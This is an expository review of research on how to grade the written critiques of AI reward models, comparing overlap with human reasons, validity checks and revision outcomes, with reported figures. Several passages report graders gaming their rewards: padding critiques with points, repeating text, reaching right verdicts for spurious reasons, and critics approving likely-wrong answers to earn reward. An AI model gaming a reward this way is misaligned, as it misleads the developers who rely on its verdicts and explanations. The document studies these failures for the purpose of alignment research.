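Suppose the annotator's only key argument about the council summaries is that B misdates the vote. A critique that mentions the date and one other key point has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so it receives the reward. If it mentions two other points, precision falls to 1/3 and F1 to exactly 0.5, and the critique receives no reward even if both of those points are true.

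The grader's total reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λ × process reward for a right one, where λ sets the weight of the critique. The four council critiques all concluded "A is better", but the three that named the date earn 1 + λ and the one that misreported the vote count earns 1. GRPO gives each of the three an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth an advantage of −1.73, for any positive λ.

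The evidence that overlap identifies sound critiques is thin. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and compared several automatic measures with their labels. The measure they chose agreed with 42 of the labels (86%). With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 73% and 93%. Even that range may be too favourable, because the researchers used the same 49 examples to choose among 21 combinations of model and measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the percentages of flawed critiques in the table, agreed with 45 of the 49 labels. Its 8% error rate is not negligible in the case where it judged 26% of critiques to be flawed, and there it was also assessing its own critiques.

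The grader also learned to exploit the measure. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it listed as many points as possible, which made it more likely to match a human one, and its benchmark scores fell. When they rewarded F1, it began repeating the same critique late in long training runs. They then instructed the matching model to give zero to any critique that repeats itself.

### A critique grader that has to keep learning

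Only 36,255 of RM-NLHF's 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. An early trial used the process reward on those pairs and an outcome reward alone on the others. This did worse than using an outcome reward on every pair, which the researchers attribute to the inconsistency between the two rewards.

MetaRM, a critique grader, learns from pairs with human critiques to predict the total reward from the prompt, the two outputs and the critique. It then supplies the process reward for pairs without human critiques. Like the main reward, this bonus applies only when the verdict is right.

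MetaRM is first trained on critiques that the grader wrote before its own training. As the grader trains, its critiques become less like those examples, and a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. At each training step, Wang and colleagues therefore first update MetaRM on the grader's latest critiques of pairs that have human critiques, then use it to score its critiques of the remaining pairs. The table shows average benchmark accuracy for graders built on two small models.

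| Reward for pairs without human critiques | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.535 | 0.617 |
| Outcome and fixed MetaRM | 0.549 | 0.627 |
| Outcome and updated MetaRM | 0.555 | 0.636 |

Adding a critique grader, even without updating it, produced most of the gain on the Qwen model and just over half on the Llama model. Updating the grader too aggressively lowered the Qwen score to 0.541, below the score with a fixed MetaRM.

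### Whether better critiques make a better grader

In the full-size experiment with the 7-billion-parameter grader, removing the process reward lowered the reported average over seven benchmarks from 0.648 to 0.616, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. Using the recalculated average of 0.634 instead of 0.648 reduces the drop to about 1.9 points. The process reward raised the score on every benchmark, but a later rerun in *EnGRICH* found almost no difference in accuracy between this method and an outcome reward alone.

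The differences were larger when Wang and colleagues had each grader pick the best of several programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model for HumanEval+, a set of coding problems with tests. Without selection, a single program passed 77.1% of the time.

| Programs to choose from | Outcome reward only | Outcome and process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

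The grader trained on verdicts alone did slightly worse than no selection, and worse still when it had more programs to choose from. This is the paper's best evidence that flawed critiques matter, because tests determined which programs were right. The gap between the graders was much smaller on MATH-500, where a single answer was right 62.9% of the time. The answer chosen from eight was right 66.0% of the time with the grader trained on verdicts alone and 67.6% with the other grader.

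They also trained a policy with each grader for 100 steps and had four language models compare the policies' answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2. On average, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons, lost 39.4% and tied the rest. The margin varied from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to under 6 with Kimi K2.5. The RM-NLHF policy's answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead, but no people judged them.

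The critiques became more specific. On HelpSteer3, RM-NLHF's critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 in the outcome-only grader's. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

### Matching reasons one at a time

A single threshold for overlap treats a critique that captures most of the human reasons the same as one that captures all of them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a finer measure, also based on HelpSteer3:

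1. GPT-5 broke annotators' comments on 1,000 pairs into separate, specific reasons. It left out vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted one another. Each pair in the final set has three to seven reasons.
2. Each of 19 language models judged the pairs and listed five reasons for its choice.
3. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, matched the two lists and scored each match from 0 to 1. Each of the model's reasons could match only one human reason, so a broad remark could not take credit for several specific ones.

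*Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human reasons that a model recovers. If a pair has four human reasons and the matches score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the model gets 2.5 out of 4, or 0.63.

One example is a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress". Annotators preferred the second response and gave four reasons. The first response left out the name "Tips", used hashtags and went over the limit, while the second failed to mention playing in advance. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response. o3's critique gave three of the four reasons, omitting only the hashtags. o3-mini's critique gave none of them. It praised the second response for its emojis and for a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of either response.

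Across all the pairs, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen3 Plus for matching the reasons, and the models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs with reasons from different annotators. The measure is therefore stable, but a critique that resembles a person's can still be unsound.

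### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

The same researchers trained graders with GRPO on a reward that multiplies the verdict by the reasons:

reward = outcome reward × average precision

The outcome reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Average precision measures how many human reasons the grader recovers and how near the top of its list they are. At each position where the grader's reason matches a human one, the researchers find the share of its reasons up to that point that match. They then add these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. If people gave three reasons and the grader matches two of them at positions 1 and 4, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 3, or 0.50. If the matches are at positions 1 and 2, it is 0.67.

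Multiplying the scores for the verdict and the reasons is stricter than adding them, which is what RM-NLHF does. With multiplication, a right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing, the same as a wrong verdict, while RM-NLHF would give it 1. The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the grader then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

The next table compares the original model with graders trained on each reward. DeepSeek-R1 did the matching and labelled the flaws.

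| Training | Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Consistency, creative writing | Reasons that praise one output without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 | 17.8% |
| Outcome reward | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62.0% |
| Outcome × reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

During training, the outcome-only grader and the grader trained on both signals earned nearly the same outcome reward, so their verdicts alone did not show that their reasons were diverging. The outcome-only grader stopped citing evidence and relied on remarks such as "Response B is more detailed". When comparing two descriptions of a fighting-game character, the model had noticed before training that one response lacked a required section. After outcome-only training, it listed spelling mistakes and formatting instead and gave none of the annotators' three reasons. The grader trained on both signals gave all three, including that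 the response had changed the game's title from "streets of rage" to "streets of anger".

Reasons improved much more on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, than on creative writing, where the combined reward did little more than prevent a decline. Verdicts also improved on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with checkable answers. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with outcome reward alone to 79.1% with the combined reward for a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Imitation of annotators' style alone is unlikely to explain those gains.

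The policy trained with the second kind of grader scored 69.1% against 62.0% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, which is the lead mentioned earlier. On the harder prompts, it scored 21.2% against 19.1%, but the margins of error overlap. *R-Align* (2026) likewise reports that penalising right verdicts with flawed reasoning, which it calls "spurious correctness", led to better policies.

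*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses "deceptive alignment" to mean that a reward model predicts the right label for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that has goals of its own and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change them. None of the paper's experiments tests whether a grader has hidden goals or knows that its reasons are poor. o3-mini's failure to count characters looks more like carelessness than deceit, and the fact that the reward never depended on the reasons is enough to explain the decline under outcome-only training.

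### What a written critique reveals about the verdict

The earlier objection that a critique need not show how the grader reached its verdict applies to both papers. A grader with good judgment may write a flawed critique. Saunders and colleagues found that models could recognise flaws that their critiques left out, so some right verdicts that look like guesses may be based on flaws the model recognised but didn't mention. Rewarding the text could also improve the explanation without changing the judging.

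Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from older software that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries the same but left the labels out, showed them correctly, swapped them or replaced them with an uninformative badge. Verdicts and explanations both moved towards the labels. An explanation that changes when only the label changes can't be a plain report of what the judge found in the text. The labels had less effect when judges first had to write notes with quoted passages and then score the summaries from those notes, which they couldn't edit.

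The critique can still influence the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that when a judge writes its reasoning first, it commits to an answer in that reasoning, and the verdict only records it. But the judge may have leaned towards an answer before it wrote the reasoning.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found evidence of both in a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing words in any order, on the task of checking factual claims. When the researchers locked in a wrong verdict and had the model write the justification, it still argued for the right answer in 44% of cases. When they supplied the corrupted justifications and had it fill in only the verdict, accuracy fell sharply, to 57.3%, so the justification did influence the verdict. When the model generated both, however, it settled on a verdict in its first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards.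 Graders that write from left to right may behave differently.

### What annotators leave out

The other main objection is that human reasons are incomplete. Someone with 50 words to justify a choice will mention only one or two points. A grader that finds a real error the annotators missed gets no credit for it, and under RM-NLHF's measure it can lose the process reward. Reasons can also be matters of taste. In the advertising example, o3 lost a quarter of its score because it did not object to hashtags, which many advertisers use.

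Some of the critiques counted as "flawed" in 26% to 44% of right verdicts may therefore be sound but different. Rationale consistency reaches only about 40%, which is also hard to interpret without knowing how often one annotator's reasons match another's. HelpSteer3 collected several justifications for each pair, so researchers could calculate this. If annotators match only half of each other's reasons, 40% is a good score.

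Incomplete references don't explain the drop in consistency after outcome-only training, since the researchers used the same human reasons as references before and after. Nor do they explain why the outcome-only grader chose worse programs when it had more to choose from. Other standards don't use human references. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), for instance, checks whether the reasons given for a right verdict identify a substantive difference between the outputs.

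### An experiment with planted errors

Planted errors, like those that contractors added to programs for CriticGPT, could show directly whether right verdicts come with sound critiques. Researchers would copy a good output, add one serious error and ask a grader to compare the copy with the original. The error makes the copy worse, so researchers can judge the critique without an annotator's opinion. Half of the altered copies should be longer than the originals and half shorter, and each copy should appear first in half of its comparisons.

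The grader would judge every pair many times to help show why it sometimes chooses correctly without naming the error. If it chooses at random, its verdict on the same pair will vary. If it follows a shortcut such as length, its verdict on each pair will be steady but right on only half of the pairs. If it detects the error but leaves it out of the critique, its verdict on each pair will be steady and right on most of them.

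Researchers could then run the test proposed earlier, in which they alter a claim in the critique before the grader gives its verdict. If the verdict never changes, the grader isn't using its critique.

To test whether sound critiques matter for training, researchers could train one grader on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and planted errors, stop when both are equally accurate, and use each to train a policy. If the two policies make equally few errors, developers can ignore a flawed critique as long as the verdict is right. If the second policy makes fewer, the accuracy of a grader's verdicts is a poor guide to how useful it will be for training. The method works for facts, code and calculations, but less well for stories or letters of condolence, which rarely have one flaw that decides which version is better.

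## Whether critiques should be graded by agreement with people or by validity

Developers who don't trust a correct verdict as evidence of a sound critique can instead grade critiques by agreement or by validity. Grading by agreement rewards a critique for giving the reasons people give for the same choice. Grading by validity rewards it for making true claims that cover what matters and support its verdict, even if nobody else would have written them.

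Supporters of agreement argue that only people can settle what matters. Checking the facts can show that Summary B of the council article misdates the vote and that Summary A leaves out the cost, but not which fault is worse for readers. A practical argument for agreement is that it seems easier for a model to recognise that two texts make the same point than to check whether the point is right. In Wang and colleagues' tests of ways to grade critiques for RM-NLHF, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their hand labels 92% of the time and GPT-5 mini 86% when the models measured overlap with a human critique, but only 73% and 49% when they judged the critiques directly.

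Sun and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a critique can differ from a reference and still be valid, or resemble one and rest on false claims. Suppose an annotator's only comment is that B has the wrong month. A critique that points out A's missing vote count is true but doesn't match the comment, while one that reads "B has the wrong month; the vote was in April" resembles the comment but gives the wrong date. Grading by agreement also gives no credit for finding flaws that annotators overlook, which becomes a bigger limitation as outputs become harder for people to check.

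### Rubrics learned from human critiques

EnGRICH is the most elaborate agreement method. It learns from a small set of human critiques what people look for, then applies this to pairs that have only preference labels. It trains on 12,000 pairs with human critiques, all from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 pairs with labels alone.

EnGRICH's critique grader, MetaCritic, has two parts:

1. A rubric writer reads the prompt and both outputs and lists one to five key points that a good critique should make. It doesn't see the label. It first learns from lists that a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, drew up from the human critiques.
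2. A checker compares the grader's critique with each key point and marks the point as matched, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the critique addresses the point and contradicts it.

If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three key points, misses one and contradicts one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted the point it contradicted, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so contradicting a key point lowers the score more than omitting it does.

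The formula doesn't count anything in the critique that isn't on the list. A true extra remark therefore doesn't lower the score, whereas under RM-NLHF's measure it can make the critique lose its reward. But a false criticism doesn't lower the score either if it concerns something the list doesn't mention.

A critique gets a reward of 0 if its verdict is wrong and 1 + 0.5 × F1 if it is right, so the critique above gets 1.33 if its verdict is right. The grader writes eight critiques for each pair. If all eight choose the wrong output, EnGRICH picks one at random and shows the grader the key points and their marks. It then asks for a new critique without revealing the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the old one. If its F1 is 0.67, its advantage is +1.17 and the other seven each get −0.17, because EnGRICH subtracts the group's average reward without dividing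 by the standard deviation. The grader then trains on the new critique as if it had written it without help, much as in Critique-GRPO. Because there are only two possible verdicts, some retries must succeed by luck, and *EnGRICH* does not compare guided retries with unguided ones.

The rubric writer also continues to train during this stage. It writes several rubrics for each pair, and each is used to score the same eight critiques. A rubric gets a higher reward if it scores critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, it must also rank critiques with the same verdict in the order that the human key points would give. On the other 48,000 pairs, the reward depends only on the verdicts.

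### What EnGRICH's gains depend on

The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks for graders built on two base models. The last four rows each show EnGRICH with one part removed, and their averages are calculated from the separate benchmark scores.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Outcome reward | 65.93 | 67.44 |
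| Matching reasons one at a time | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |
| EnGRICH without guided retries | 68.26 | 69.29 |
| EnGRICH without the F1 reward | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| EnGRICH with key points used only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.19 | 67.36 |
| EnGRICH with the rubric writer frozen | 66.24 | 66.68 |

EnGRICH beats outcome reward by about three points on both models. The F1 reward contributes more than two points and the guided retries about one.

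The rubric writer in the last row is frozen, so it knows only what it learned from human critiques before the grader's training began. The grader did worse with this writer's rubrics than with no F1 reward, and on Gemma it did worse than with outcome reward alone. So human critiques alone don't produce the gain. The rubric writer has to keep adapting, and on four-fifths of the pairs it adapts to verdicts. Human critiques still help, since the grader improved as the number available rose from zero to 12,000. The checker hardly improved, so an untrained model might do its job just as well.

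EnGRICH also reduced the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques. On Gemma, the share was 17%, compared with 26% without the F1 reward. But these figures come from RM-NLHF's overlap measure, so the critiques agreed more closely with people but may not have been more accurate.

Better evidence comes from training policies with the graders. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy scored 84.8% on IFEval before training. After 100 steps of training with one of the Gemma graders, it scored 83.7% with the outcome-only grader, 84.1% with RM-NLHF and 87.1% with EnGRICH. IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer followed its instructions, so agreement with annotators can't have inflated these scores.

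### Why the overlap method did worse in the rerun

In EnGRICH's rerun, RM-NLHF beat outcome reward by 0.3 points on Qwen and trailed it by 0.2 points on Gemma. In RM-NLHF's own report, the lead was about 1.9 points when recalculated over all seven benchmarks. Six of the seven benchmarks are the same in both papers, so other differences probably explain more of the gap between the two results.

One difference is the starting models. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 52% as a judge before training, while the models in the rerun averaged about 63%. A weaker judge reaches more of its right verdicts by luck, so a process reward has more to correct. The rerun also used less data, with 12,000 human critiques instead of 36,000, and 60,000 pairs instead of 164,000.

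How advantages are calculated may matter too. RM-NLHF used standard GRPO, which gave an advantage of +0.58 to each of the three council critiques that named the date and −1.73 to the one that misreported the vote count. The rerun did not divide by the standard deviation, so with a process reward of 0.5 the advantages would be about +0.13 and −0.38. The process reward would then have much less influence in groups where every verdict is right, the groups it was designed for. EnGRICH also trained without this division and still improved, so this can't be the whole explanation. However, its F1 reward can distinguish critiques that would all pass RM-NLHF's test.

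Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, and differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points could be chance. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Together, the two papers suggest that rewarding overlap with human critiques has a small benefit that depends on the setup.

The method that matches reasons one at a time scored slightly below outcome reward on both models, coming within 0.1 points on Qwen. But the comparison is uneven. The method trained on 12,000 pairs, while outcome reward trained on 60,000, because it can use only pairs with human reasons.

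### References written by a model

R-Align has a stricter rule. The grader scores 1 if its verdict is right and its critique includes the decisive reasons from a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments into one explanation. The other training data had only labels, so Gemini received the label and explained why the preferred output was better. It had to support the label in every case, using tone or formatting if the outputs had no important differences. On the pairs with only labels, R-Align therefore rewards agreement with a model's defence of a human choice, even when that choice was mistaken.

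A comparison of two graders, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, prompted the method. They had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. On HelpSteer3, when the graders reached the right verdict, their reasons failed to match the reference 59% of the time for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B.

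The next table shows how training changed Qwen3-14B as a grader. The last column gives an 8-billion-parameter policy's average score on eight benchmarks after training with each grader. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

| Grader | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
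| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Across the graders tested, the policy's score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs on which the grader gave both the right verdict and reasons that matched the reference, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with accuracy alone. These figures come from only a handful of graders, two of which were trained to match such references. Still, they suggest that checking whether a grader's reasons match gives information about its usefulness that accuracy doesn't.

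*R-Align* concedes that a choice can have several valid justifications, but argues that this rarely matters in practice because strong models mostly give the same reasons. For example, when GPT-5 in its thinking mode reached the right verdict, its reasons failed to match the reference only 3% to 12% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, at under 6%, but it had written the references and also judged the matches.

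The figures also depend on whose reasons are used as the reference. On HelpSteer3, R-Align counted 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts as having flawed reasons. Wang and colleagues counted 26%, but they used the annotators' own critiques as the reference and applied a different test.

### Checking the claims themselves

Sun and colleagues grade critiques without a reference explanation. Their method, DeCert, has the grader write its critique in a fixed format, with observations about each output, a winner on each criterion and a final verdict. DeCert turns the critique into a graph that links each conclusion to the observations that support it. It then applies three tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

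- **Soundness:** a model checks whether each claim is true and whether it follows from the claims beneath it. A conclusion is only as valid as the weakest claim it depends on.
- **Coverage:** another model, which has not seen the critique, lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison and weights them by importance. The critique gets credit for the issues that it addresses with valid claims.
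- **Support for the verdict:** each criterion has a fixed weight. DeCert adds up the weights as unfavourably to the verdict as the critique allows, so a criterion that the critique leaves open counts fully against it.

The overall score is the geometric mean:

score = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

For general requests, correctness and following instructions each have a weight of 0.30, completeness has 0.25 and clarity has 0.15. Suppose the issue list for the council summaries contains B's wrong date (importance 3) and A's missing details (importance 2). Three critiques that all choose A would then score as follows.

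| Critique | Soundness | Coverage | Support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gets the vote count wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B misdates the vote | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| B misdates the vote, A is less complete, and they are equal on instructions and clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The second critique's support score is (1 + 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.30. An annotator could easily have written that critique, in which case it would get full marks for agreement. DeCert gives it a lower score because it doesn't show that the date outweighs everything else.

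The geometric mean prevents strength on one test from making up for failure on another. A critique that scores 1, 1 and 0 gets an overall score of 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.67.

DeCert uses these scores to build training pairs for DPO. For each comparison, it collects three critiques from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts are right and some wrong, it pairs the best critique with the worst, always ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. If all eight verdicts are right, it pairs the highest-scoring critique with the lowest, provided their scores differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs are of this second kind.

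One such pair concerns the time light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Output A gives the right answer, 6.62 hours, and output B gives about five minutes because of a conversion error. Both critiques rank A higher. One identifies the error and scores 0.98. The other calls the five-minute answer "factually correct", favours A mainly for its presentation, and scores 0.49.

Training improved the graders most when the test required the correct verdict in both orders of the two outputs. On HelpSteer3, a Llama grader with 8 billion parameters rose from 45.2% to 60.0%, and a Qwen grader rose from 53.6% to 62.9%. These gains are over the untrained models, so they include the benefit of learning from correct verdicts. DeCert led graders trained on verdicts from the same data by about three to four points on each of two other benchmarks.

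Adding the equal-verdict pairs to outcome-only training raised accuracy in both orders on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%. When Sun and colleagues built the pairs with an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, accuracy was 43.0%, lower than without the pairs. Because changing the averaging formula can lower accuracy by about ten points, the method needs testing on more models before developers rely on it.

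Sun and colleagues also tested the scores by altering 2,000 critiques. The combined score fell noticeably for 90% of critiques with invented evidence, 92% of those with a reversed verdict and 67% of those with key issues removed. It also fell for about a fifth of critiques when the only change was to add true but irrelevant details.

The two standards overlap more than the dispute suggests. DeCert uses no human reasons in training, yet it raised a measure of agreement with human reasons from 0.21 to 0.26. Its weak point is coverage, because a critique must address the issues that matter as well as make true claims, and DeCert relies on GPT-4o-mini to choose those issues. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's lists with 500 sets of issues marked by people. The lists contained only 29% of the issues people marked, and only 32% of the listed issues matched one that people marked. Either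 the model often misses what matters or people leave out a great deal, and the comparison can't show which.

### Checking whether reported errors exist

Deciding what matters is easier for mathematical proofs, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a serious error. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader that lists the errors in a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first, the grader's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could earn full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly while listing errors that weren't there.

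To prevent this, they added a critique grader, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the mark. Mathematicians had scored a set of the grader's critiques on these questions, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their scores. The grader's reward became

reward = format × closeness of the mark × meta-verifier's score

If the mark is exactly right but the meta-verifier gives the list of errors 0, the grader earns nothing.

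The meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. The grader had been trained to raise that score, so the increase doesn't show how many false alarms a mathematician would still have found.

The meta-verifier can confirm an error the grader reports, but it isn't asked to look for errors the grader missed. To reduce missed errors, Shao and colleagues have the grader check each proof many times. A proof gets the lowest mark from these checks if enough of the critiques giving that mark are each confirmed by a majority of meta-verifier checks. If no check finds a genuine error, the proof gets a 1. Other proofs go to experts or are discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling of proofs in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they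 don't give a figure.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with mathematicians marking the proofs. These results show that a policy can learn a great deal from a grader of this kind, but the paper has no comparison without the meta-verifier, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

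DeepSeekMath-V2 combines the two standards in a way the other methods don't. People judge the grader's own critique instead of writing one for it to match, so a mathematician can give the grader full credit for finding an error that no reference mentions.

### Who grades the critique grader

A critique grader is a model that can be wrong, so its judgments need checking too. If another model checks them, that model also needs checking, especially if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The final check has to come from outside the models, such as a person's audit or an error that researchers planted. The methods above differ in how many model judgments come before that check.

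| Source | What its critique grader looks for | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Overlap with a human critique | 49 critiques labelled by hand |
| *EnGRICH* | Key points learned from human critiques | GPT-5.5's judgments on 200 pairs |
| *R-Align* | Decisive reasons in a reference | People's judgments of 53 critiques |
| Sun and colleagues | Sound claims, coverage and support | 2,000 altered critiques and 500 sets of human issues |
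| Shao and colleagues | Reported errors that exist and justify the mark | Comparison of automatic labels with experts' judgments, no figures given |

The check in *R-Align* also covered only whether each critique was consistent with the reference, not whether the reference was right. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions on consistency agreed closely with people's (an F1 of 0.90).

### A test with independent experts

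A fairer test would use only cases where the critique that scores higher for agreement with people scores lower for validity. To find them, researchers would collect several critiques of the same pair of outputs, all with the right verdict, and score each one on both standards.

Experts who had written none of the references would then audit both critiques without knowing which one each standard favoured. They would check every claim against the outputs and outside sources, note any decisive flaw that a critique missed, and choose the sounder critique. Two experts should audit each case separately, and a case on which they can't agree shouldn't count for either standard.

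With 200 usable cases, a 60% to 40% split would be unlikely to arise by chance. If each audit took 50 minutes, as a contractor's code review did in the CriticGPT study, the experts would need about 330 hours. Researchers should report results for facts, code and proofs separately from those for stories and letters. Validity is most likely to prove the better standard for the first group, where experts can look up or work out the answer. On the second group, experts may disagree as often as ordinary readers do, in which case the reasons given by the text's intended readers may be the only standard available.

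## Whether a critique should be graded by the revision it produces

A third standard counts a critique as good if the answer improves when a model, the *reviser*, rewrites it following the critique's advice. This doesn't require human reasons to compare the critique with, or a model to judge whether each claim is valid. In the council example, the remark "B puts the vote in May; the article has March" leads the reviser to correct the month. The false remark about the vote count probably doesn't lead to a correction.

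Supporters of grading a critique by its revision point out that very different critiques can lead to the same correct answer. A revised answer is also often easier to check than a list of reasons, because a program has tests and a math problem has an answer key. Methods such as Critique-GRPO train the policy on successful revisions, whereas grading critiques by their revisions usually trains the critic and keeps the reviser fixed.

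### A small critic for a large model

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of grading a critique by the revision it produces. The critic was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. The reviser was GPT-3, which is more than 200 times as large and stayed unchanged throughout training. The critic first learned to imitate existing critiques, then trained with PPO on a reward that depended only on GPT-3's revision.

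One task was to sort a list of words alphabetically, with the reward

reward = 1 − (word edits needed to correct the list) / (length of the longer list)

If the right list is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revision leaves out "mug", one edit would correct it and the reward is 0.75. For summaries and for plans of everyday tasks, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a reference output. RL4F therefore needs reference answers, but its reinforcement learning stage doesn't need reference critiques.

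| Source of the critique | Lists sorted correctly | Plans (ROUGE-1) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed sentence "Improve the answer." | 65.9% | 15.8 | 54.3 |
| Critic trained by imitation | 38.9% | 19.4 | 53.2 |
| RL4F | 66.1% | 22.1 | 55.1 |
| Reference critiques | 75.9% | 40.7 | 58.3 |

GPT-3's first attempts sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly, so feedback from the imitation critic made the results much worse. The critic had been trained on artificial errors unlike the ones GPT-3 makes, and reinforcement learning fixed this problem. But on lists, RL4F scored only 0.2 points higher than a sentence with no information about the error, a difference of about two lists in the test set of 1,000. Its lead was clearer on plans, but there it still scored far below human critiques.

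### Programs that must pass tests

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced word overlap, a crude check, with the tests of competitive programming problems. Their critic and reviser both started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The critic analyses a program, suggests changes and ends with a verdict. They first trained it to imitate critiques that the model had written with access to the test results. They then trained it with GRPO, sampling several critiques of the same program and having the reviser write a new program from each. A critique received a reward of 1 if the resulting program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

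The table shows results on CodeContests, as percentages of all problems. The critic doesn't see test results at this stage.

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong programs corrected | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Trained by imitation | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Trained on revisions | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Trained on revisions, five rounds | 16.2 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

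The trained critic also helped a stronger reviser. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the problems alone, 21.0% after criticising itself and 23.0% with critiques from the smaller, trained model. Gains elsewhere were less consistent. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%).

The revision reward barely improved the critic's verdicts. Their macro-F1 rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation, which drew on the test results, and then only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning.

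### Why revision rewards can make a critic timid

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that this weakness can stall training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 critic on GSM8K problems. The reviser, built on the same base model, had already learned to follow critiques. They tried three rewards:

- **Revised answer:** 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Change:** the revision's score minus the original answer's score.
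- **Correction:** 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 if the revision is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic tend to advise no change, so it spoiled fewer right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The correction reward made it advise changes more readily, so it corrected more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones. Under every reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rewards depend on the reviser's answers and not on the critic's verdict.

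Under the first two rewards, a critic can score higher by approving an answer that is probably wrong. Suppose that when the critic objects, the reviser fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 40% of right ones, and that it changes nothing when the critic approves. If the answer is wrong with probability p, objecting gains 0.2p and loses 0.4(1 − p) under the first reward, so it raises the expected reward only when p is above 67%. The second reward has the same threshold, because the critique doesn't affect the original answer's score. The correction reward reduces the loss to 0.08(1 − p), so objecting raises the expected reward when p is above 29%.

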